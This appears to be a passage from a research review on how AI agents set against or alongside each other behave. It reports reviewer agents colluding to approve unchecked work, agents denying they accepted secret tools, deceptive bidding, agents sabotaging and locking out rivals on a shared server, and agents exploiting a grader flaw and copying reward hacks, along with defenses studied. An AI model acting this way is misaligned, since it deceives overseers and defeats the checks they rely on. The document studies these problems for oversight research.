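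Of the 522 sessions mentioned in the first section, 130 passed the critics on the first attempt. Critics for code and charts resolved 344 of the other 392, and a final critic resolved 7 of the remaining 48. The critics therefore caught 90% of the problems, if every session they sent back was faulty. Any false alarm that ended in approval is counted as a success. Repeated attempts accounted for 39% of what customers paid for the 392 sessions.

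One session shows the kind of fault the critics caught. The system had to match nine invoices against a company's expense records. The code critic noticed that invoice numbers were missing for one supplier, dates for another and totals for a third, and the executors needed up to four attempts to extract them. A reviewer with a list of required fields could catch all of these omissions, whether or not it had anything to gain from finding them.

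It is also unclear how far these agents are rivals. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe them as having common goals and opposing incentives, but don't describe any reward that one agent earns when another fails. The opposition comes from the agents' roles, with the planner pushing for completeness, the executor for practicality and the critic for correctness.

The two baselines were a single agent and a single agent that checked its own answer. The full collective adds critics, but it also differs from both baselines in its planning, written criteria, mix of models and number of attempts. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require running the same collective twice, once with critics that gain from finding faults and once with critics that do not.

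### Cooperative teams that approve too much

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that cooperative teams with reviewers were often less careful than a single agent, which suggests that a second look is not enough. Their paper, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared the consultancy and software team described in the first section with single agents doing the same jobs. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met business goals better but scored worse on ethics.

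In one run, a software team built a news recommender that was supposed to limit misinformation. One agent wrote in the documentation that it would, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for the program that a single agent wrote. A reviewer could have found the fault by comparing the code with the documentation, but reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

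The gap depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consultancy but was as large as before in the recommender task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models.

*Aligning AI Teams* reports tests of possible remedies. A team of one manager and eight coders writes a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The team's instructions are to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. No program can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating only 27 of them, the fewest that meets the 95% target, would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measures which goal the agents sacrifice.

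With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with the older Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a news recommender like the one above, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

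The researchers tried three ways of organizing review: each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. In all three, a coder could not finish until the reviewer approved. They ran each layout with and without instructions to test how the work affected the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap.

Two other changes combined worked much better. The manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought the sepsis programs back to the single-agent level and the recommenders to within a few points of it, except with Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points short.

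To find out why, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage remained after accounting for these three behaviors. The table gives the results for the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught.

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviors |
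|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Lead and specification | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead helped mainly because someone now tested the whole program and acted on the result, which counteracts diffusion of responsibility. The specification seems to have helped by making every agent more cautious. In the recommender task, the three behaviors explained much less of the gap.

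All the agents in these teams had the same goals, and no reviewer gained by finding a fault, so the experiments test review, not rivalry. They also used only Claude models. The ordinary reviewers often lacked a strong reason to run the complete program. A rival paid a bounty for every missed sepsis case it found would have had one, but it would also have had a reason to ignore the cost of treatment. And it could not have fixed what it found unless the principal gave it the safety lead's authority.

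### When both reviewers miss the same fault

A second look is worth less if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, and each reviewer misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If the correlation between the reviewers' misses is 0.6, the chance that both miss an error is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The chance rises to 20% at a correlation of 1, because the second reviewer then catches no errors that the first missed.

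At a correlation of 0.6, the second reviewer misses 68% of the faults that the first one missed. An independent reviewer that missed 68% of *all* faults would be just as useful in that role. A principal who already has one good reviewer may therefore gain more from adding a much weaker model with different blind spots than from adding a second copy of the good one.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much pairs of models could gain from each other. They imagined a judge that always sides with whichever model is right, and counted how many of the better model's errors it would remove. Pairing GPT-4 with Llama 2 would remove more than 30% of those errors, while pairing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 would remove almost none. In general, models from different companies were less likely to be wrong together. These are old models, and a real judge would capture only part of the gain.

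Vijayaraghavan and colleagues model their critics as making independent errors. They multiply the share of sessions with a problem (75%) by the share that got past the code and chart critics (12.2%) and the share of those that also got past the final critic (85.4%). The result is 7.8%, which they say matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. But the match is not evidence of independence, because all three shares come from the same counts:

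392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522.

The result would be the same however strongly the critics' errors were correlated. The drop from one layer to the next is more informative. The code and chart critics settled 88% of the problem sessions that reached them, but the final critic settled only 15% of the rest. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a difference between the faults settled early and those left over. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the remaining rejections to unclear requests, users' tastes and unusual cases, which no critic had the information to judge.

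A copy of the author can still be a useful reviewer, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, each with one model as both author and reviewer. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged 76% to 91% of the solutions. When they misjudged a solution, it was mostly by approving a wrong one, as one would expect if author and reviewer shared some blind spots.

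Opposition can do little about faults that a reviewer's training never taught it to recognize, because a bounty for finding errors does not help the reviewer see them. To catch those faults, the principal needs a reviewer with different training or different evidence, or a test that settles the question without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

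## Do AI agents set against each other collude?

AI agents do collude in experiments, but how much a principal can learn from this depends on how the collusion began. In some experiments, researchers instruct agents to favor each other. In others, they offer agents a secret way to cooperate and count how many accept. Experiments are most useful when researchers give agents an ordinary task with ordinary rewards and watch whether they collude, because a principal will not tell its reviewers to collude. The clearest case of spontaneous collusion comes from agents that review each other's work.

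### How reviewers come to approve work they can't check

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed earlier the same year for *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Two agents work side by side for ten episodes. In each episode, both do a small task, such as deciding whether a program has a bug, then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and messages are limited to about 1,000, so the complete log never arrives and an agent that follows the rule has to reject every time.

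After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct, and both earn 10 points for each correct verdict. Each agent also writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

The two agents never approved each other's work in the first episode, but in 93.6% of runs across ten models, they later approved work that was missing the log. A typical agent rejects correct work and then learns that its verdict was wrong. After a few such episodes, it writes in its notes that a missing log is no reason to reject automatically, and it starts accepting work without one.

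Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may only record a decision the agent had already made, but a principal can still monitor them.

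On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which both agents approved without the log ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The share was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ten models at its own tasks.

### Why blind approval pays

If the other agent's work is right with probability *p*, a reviewer without the log earns on average 10*p* points from its verdict by accepting and 10(1 − *p*) by rejecting. Accepting therefore scores higher whenever *p* is above one half, and the advantage grows as agents improve.

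The principal could add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Say a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. The average rewards are then

accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*.

Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

| Chance the work is right | Points for accepting blindly | Points for rejecting | Penalty needed (λ) |
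|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

Qwen3.6 agents solved 87% of their tasks, so the penalty would have to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. The principal would also have to know *p*, which varies between tasks and changes during training. With a very large penalty, rare failures would dominate what the agent learns.

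The agents can collude here without a deal because accepting earns an agent more whatever the other agent does. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the worker has to offer the supervisor a favor, and in the repeated game each agent has to fear the other's revenge. Repetition matters here because it gives the agents feedback, which accumulates in their memory.

It is also a milder kind of collusion than a bribe, since no agent could follow the rule and still earn many points. But the principal still loses the check. Untrained Qwen3.6 agents rejected only a quarter of the faulty work across all games, including those in which the log could not arrive.

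The agents in this game are peers who earn points for accurate verdicts. A rival rewarded only for exposing faults would gain nothing by approving, so this pressure would not affect it. The result therefore applies most directly to cooperative teams and to neutral reviewers who are rewarded for being right.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

Luo and colleagues' remedy, which they call PROVE, is to train agents with a reward that depends on whether the evidence arrived.

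| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

When the log is missing, an agent now does better by rejecting than by accepting, no matter how often the other agent is right. It does better still by reaching a correct verdict with the log, so the agents have a reason to send complete logs when they can. The change affects only the signal that adjusts the model, and the agents still see the original points and feedback during the game.

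The training also gives each message and private note credit for the verdicts it influences, and rewards the agents for doing their own tasks correctly. After four rounds, agents trained without the task reward solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with the full method.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 six-episode games, then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents approved without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents' success rate at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. Collusion also stayed below 2% when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

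When a trained agent was paired with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, but its partner still did so in 69%. A principal could therefore protect a check by training only the reviewer, though this is unlikely to improve the reviewer's partner.

However, the reward depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether the reviewer read it carefully. Once the log arrives, a reviewer that accepts everything still earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect reviewer. Luo and colleagues' totals imply that in games where the log could be sent, trained agents accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces and untrained agents accepted 18 of 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PROVE clearly taught the agents to follow the rule about logs, but there is little evidence that it made them better at finding faults.

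The method also needs a rule that names the required evidence, and a way to check that the evidence has arrived which the agents cannot tamper with. "Approve code only after the tests pass" is such a rule. Many questions about honesty don't fit a rule like this, because somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Luo and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, using one model and one game.

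### Habits that outlast the reward

A principal who discovers collusion might stop rewarding it or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested both responses in a shorter version of the same game. Cahyono saved each pair's history after the agents approved each other's work twice without the log, then restarted the game from that point with one change. The table shows how often both agents kept approving without the log, with 15 saved histories for each model.

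| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
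| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion but not to continue it. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, so accepting earned 10*p* − 10 points, which is never more than zero. Rejecting was the better choice at any *p*, yet most agents kept accepting over the four episodes that followed. The incentive analysis therefore explains how this collusion begins better than why it continues.

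Replacing an agent was less effective than it appears from the zeros. After the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept too. Even when the newcomer ran on a different model, collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents started afresh. This is evidence against relying on rotation alone, at least when accepting without the log is rewarded with any partner.

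Wiping both memories worked, but deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts usually did not. A full wipe also removes whatever else the agents have learned about their work. Removing the message limit worked best. When complete logs could be sent, colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work with planted faults. They did much better than the agents in Luo and colleagues' games, perhaps because planted faults are easier to notice than mistakes made by a copy of the reviewer.

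Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer might also give up the habit more easily.

### Sellers that stop undercutting each other

Market games test whether agents collude when they are real rivals. In a *Bertrand* game, sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers choose the cheapest, so a seller can win customers by undercutting the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes games in which three to eight agents each tried to maximize their own profit and all paid the same wholesale price. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

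Matching prices alone would not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also end up at the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the matched prices were. But *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found that sellers could drift into keeping prices high without a communication channel or any instruction to collude.

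Sellers can collude because their contest is not zero-sum. They all earn more when prices stay high, at the buyers' expense. Two review teams would be in the same position if the principal only ranked them against each other, because both could check less carefully without changing their ranking. Debaters in a zero-sum contest usually would not be in this position.

Similar agents don't always cooperate, however. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment. This supports the earlier argument that copies can coordinate without a deal, but shows that they may coordinate on an outcome that is bad for them. The same post describes agents that had conflicting instructions and sabotaged each other's work.

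Using different models may reduce collusion less than one would hope. According to Cahyono, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models of different sizes still colluded. Adding sellers generally reduced collusion, though not at every step.

### Agents that accept a secret ally

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a way to collude and left them free to refuse. One of their games is a four-player bluffing card game in which a player lays cards face down and states what they are, and the next player can challenge the claim. The next player's choice resembles a reviewer's choice between disputing an author's claim and letting it pass.

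Before play, an agent could accept either a private channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint that both would share. The offer stated that the tool was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but often accepted them when the description left out the unfairness. Four newer models showed a similar pattern.

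| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hint, called unfair | Hint, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Some models may have seen the offer as a legitimate move because it appeared to come from the game's designer. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that attribution, GPT-4.1 accepted the channel 52% of the time, down from 100%, but most of the original twelve models behaved as before.

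Some agents also hid what they had done. In 456 follow-up tests, the newer models denied accepting a secret tool 72 times, almost always when the questioner could see only their public report, not the record. Claude Opus 5 never denied it. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were open to everyone, so its denials were not specific to collusion. A principal should still rely on logs rather than on what agents report about their alliances.

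The researchers then let four small models play with the tools. Players with a private channel challenged 30.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% without one, and their average score tripled. About three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

All four players were rivals, but two of them could gain by colluding against the other two. Two agents in a debate have no other contestant to exploit, so opposed rewards protect a debate better than they protect a league, a tournament, or a conference where authors review each other.

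### Instructed and uninstructed alliances

Agents that collude when told to may not collude otherwise. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested both cases in cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. They gave two agents in each team a private channel. In one version they gave the pair no further instructions about the channel, and in the other they told the pair to maximize its own combined reward.

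A model rated the private messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers also measured whether the pair came closer than its teammates to the best result each could have achieved. Both measures cover 19 models and are relative to teams without a private channel.

| | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 | 15 |
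| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 | 15 |

Without the instruction, the rating rose by 0.51 on average, which is unlikely to be chance. The pair's average advantage did not measurably change, and 11 of 19 models is close to the half expected if the channel had no effect. Some of the talk that raised the rating may have been ordinary coordination, such as two agents agreeing not to pick the same job. In a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, the pair did gain an advantage, but the researchers chose that model because its first result was high.

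Experiments in which agents are told to collude are therefore a poor guide to how often collusion will occur. They are more useful for testing defenses, because the researchers know there is collusion to catch.

### Rules, audits and deposits

The easiest defense is to tell agents not to collude. According to Cahyono, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce rather than what price to charge. A rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the agents' instructions, but it worked when it was enforced. Huang and colleagues also found that warnings were often not enough when agents still gained from colluding.

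Warnings worked better in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment. When the offer itself raised ethical concerns, the larger models among the original twelve accepted it at most 16% of the time. A warning may work better when an agent faces one clear decision than when it drifts into collusion over many rounds.

Nakamura and colleagues tested two defenses. Auditing the private channel reduced the pair's advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. In another task, dishonest agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. 8 of 40 agents believed it, but none did when everyone had a reliable record of the colleague's schedule. Both defenses are practical for a review team, but auditing messages would not catch sellers who coordinate through public prices, or reviewers who have each learned to approve without the evidence.

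In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose making collusion risky for the agents who take part. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. The first to report a planned collusion, with evidence, receives the deposits of the others involved. Reporting is anonymous and requires a second deposit, which the agent loses if the report proves false.

If *n* agents collude and each gains *G*, the deposit *D* has to satisfy

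(*n* − 1)*D* ≥ *G*.

Suppose colluders take control of 100 tasks, each worth $10 in profit, and split the profit equally. With two colluders, each gains $500 and a whistleblower would collect only one deposit, so the deposit must be at least $500. With three, each gains about $333 and a whistleblower would collect two deposits, so a deposit of about $167 is enough. Pairs require the largest deposit, which is a problem for review because the most likely colluders there are one author and one reviewer.

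In simulations, Liu and colleagues placed two to five of ten agents in a colluding group. With no deposit, the agents always colluded. With a deposit equal to the pay for ten tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still colluded 63% of the time. Without anonymity, DeepSeek's rate rose to 85%. With no reward for reporting, even a deposit four times as large left it at 53%. These results support both parts of the design, but the agents were responding to invented money in a game whose rules explained the payoffs. The results do not show that a deposit would stop a habit like the one Cahyono studied, which survived a direct penalty.

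The scheme also needs an honest manager who can confirm a report. Liu and colleagues do this by watching whether the accused agents act as the whistleblower predicted. This works when colluders do something visible, such as blocking a path or taking over a queue of tasks. But if a reviewer plans to overlook a fault, the manager will see only an approval, and must find the fault independently to confirm the report.

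## Do competing agents expose cheating, or cheat and sabotage?

Agents that don't collude may still fail to expose each other. In the experiments below, some agents reported cheating without any reward for doing so. Others exaggerated, copied the cheating or attacked their rivals' work. The outcome depended on the model and on what the rules let an agent gain by being honest.

### A threat of elimination

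*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) added competition to a group discussion by changing the prompt. Four leading models of the time each proposed answers to a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that only one could win, that the loser would be removed from the platform, and that completing the task came first.

Another model rated the answers for exaggeration, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, and these ratings together make up an "over-competition" score. For questions with a right answer, the table shows the share of answers that contained it. For the other tasks, it shows factuality, a score from 0 to 1 for how well web search results supported the claims.

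| Task and measure | No contest | Contest | Contest with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

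Competition did the most damage on tasks with no single right answer, where a principal most needs honest agents. The fair judge, another model that scored each proposal and gave advice after every round, restored more than half of the lost factuality on research questions. But accuracy on search questions fell to half its level under competition alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

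Letting the agents vote on the worst proposal also reduced over-competition. But as the group shrank, agents more often voted against an opponent to save themselves, much as people marked down their competitors in the envelope and tomato experiments.

Afterward, the researchers told each agent in one questionnaire that it had won and in another that it had lost. o3 blamed the rules for its excessive competitiveness 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. Two of the other models showed the opposite pattern, so an agent's own account of why it misbehaved is poor evidence. The prompt also combined a contest with a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

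### Bidders whose claims nobody can check

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a client's contract in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real skills, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed, while an auditor with access to the profiles counted false claims. Even without permission to lie, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions.

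Each agent then reviewed a past session and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Its win rate rose much more than its lying, so it probably also learned other ways to write a better bid.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies work better than honest ones in unfamiliar scenarios. Qwen won in all nine new scenarios with a strategy that encouraged deception, compared with two thirds with one that encouraged honesty. This is a small test, and agents were not very honest even under the strategies that encouraged honesty. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session under those strategies, compared with fewer than four under strategies developed without any guidance.

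In another version, the bidders could question each other over several turns. False claims remained about as common, appearing in 80% to 92% of sessions. A bidder could point out a contradiction but could not prove a lie, because it could not see its rival's profile. A reviewer would have the same problem if it could read an author's report but not the files behind it.

These experiments changed only the agents' instructions, but training can also make agents ruthless. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Anderson also warns that rewarding agents for their apparent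 contribution to a team would encourage them to claim credit dishonestly and hide their work from each other.

### Three agents on one server

Anthropic tested agents that could not all succeed. Three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

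The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, although all three were only following instructions. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as a rival's.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In many truces, across all models, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. But greater ability did not reliably prevent sabotage. Agents running on Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, so the 98% includes some episodes with serious sabotage.

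A truce can also hide a different kind of dishonesty. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one, the agent writing its version in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions. A principal who saw only the agreement would have thought the test was fair.

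### One hundred mathematicians

In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers described a run in which cheating and whistleblowing both appeared without prompting. They wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. Clark's *Import AI 472* and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* give detailed accounts.

The researchers gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove in a formal language that a program could check. Some were easy and others were unsolved problems. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library that automatically published every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect any attempt and give it no credit. Only the first agent to submit an accepted proof for a problem got credit, and the problem then closed permanently.

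In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let false proofs pass. Its submissions went into the library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents used the flaw without much hesitation, and five more did so after first holding back. Another 24 refused and raised the alarm, and 62 never noticed. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, then, 24 objected and 14 took part. These groups overlapped somewhat, because some agents that had switched to cheating also reported the flaw and suggested repairs.

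The objectors worked hard to stop the cheating. One audited the library, warned three colleagues privately, demanded disqualifications and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it and announced it on the public board. But nobody was reading the channel for complaints during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize whoever submitted it.

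According to The Next Web, the same behavior appeared in other independent runs. The exact shares may still vary widely between runs, because they depend on when someone finds the flaw and how many problems are left.

### What the first-come rule did to honest agents

Once the cheating began, a problem closed about every 48 seconds. If the problems closed at a steady rate and in random order, an honest agent that needed 10 more minutes to finish a proof would have had a 37% chance of its problem closing first. That chance would have been 74% for an agent that needed 20 more minutes and 100% for one that needed 30.

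Each new cheat also left the remaining honest agents with less time, which gave them more reason to cheat. Clark reports that some agents began cheating after cheaters repeatedly took problems they had been doing real work on. Others saw false proofs enter the library without consequences and concluded that the threat of detection was a bluff.

Even a credible threat would have been too weak, because a detected cheat earned no credit, the same as an honest failure to find a proof. Cheating could therefore only help an agent that was stuck on a problem. As with an auditor's false reports, the penalty has to be large when detection is rare. If the grader catches one cheat in five and cancels its credit, it also has to deduct more than the credit for four problems.

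The same rule left agents nothing to gain by exposing a cheat. When an agent proved a rival's submission false, the problem stayed closed to everyone. In debate, by contrast, an agent wins by discrediting a false claim. A principal could create a similar incentive by reopening the problem and giving the agent that exposed the false proof the first chance to solve it. The principal would have to verify each accusation, or agents would have a reason to challenge sound proofs. Verification is fairly easy in formal mathematics once the grader has been repaired.

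Another way to protect slow, honest work is to let agents reserve a problem. In *Agent Hunt* (2026), four coding agents competed for bounties on mathematical theorems. An agent could pay 10% of a theorem's bounty for the exclusive right to collect the full amount within 24 hours, and could hold up to ten reservations. If the fee is not refundable, reserving a theorem is worthwhile only for an agent with more than a 10% chance of proving it. A reservation removes the race to finish first, but it would not stop the agent from submitting a false proof.

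### Cheating without a contest

We can't tell from the DeepMind run whether agents copied the cheat because they were losing or because they had seen it accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, removed the competition. In 17 experiments, 20,111 coding agents worked on problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task.

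Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of every member's submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The comparison between 94% and 4% is not entirely fair, because accepted cheats were more likely to appear on problems where cheating was easy. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled what the record contained. When it held no accepted cheat, 44% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, along with 17% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and 9% of GPT-4.1 agents. A single accepted cheat raised Luna's share to 96%, Terra's to 58% and GPT-4.1's to 86%.

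Luna's high starting rate probably came from one sentence in the team instructions that told agents code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when they did not see it and had an empty record. So a principal can encourage cheating just by describing how an automatic check works.

None of these agents lost anything when a teammate cheated, so cheating can spread without competition. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. They may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code fails. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, but showing agents a working cheat without information about its source raised the number that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

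Cheating could carry over to the next problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on their next problem, compared with 32% of agents who had first worked with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agent therefore worked better here than in Cahyono's experiments on collusion, where newcomers often learned to collude.

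Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Claude models have copied cheats, though. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed agents ten submissions by another agent that had learned to cheat in training. In one version of this test, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the cheat in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. A principal would have to test a model in the team where it will work, while it can see other agents' cheats.

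### Warnings and rejections

Vaid also tested several ways to stop cheating from spreading. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. The figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| What the agent saw with the cheat | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 96% |
| Accepted, with a chat warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
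| Accepted, then reversed after an audit | 68% |
| No label | 64% |
| A verdict from an AI reviewer, nearly always "rejected" | 34% |
| No label, with a chat warning from an honest teammate | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and a third of the agents who saw it cheated anyway. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid leaves this for future research. Hu and colleagues also found that code review reduced the number of cheats in finished work, though separate reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions.

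A warning worked well if it came before the cheat had been accepted, but poorly if it came afterward. More warnings reduced cheating further. In an experiment with one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning placed next to an honest agent's code in the record had almost no effect.

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round, along with some honest agents, and no submission had a label. After three more rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating when the planted honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating did not persist here, although it had within a single conversation.

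### When no one reports

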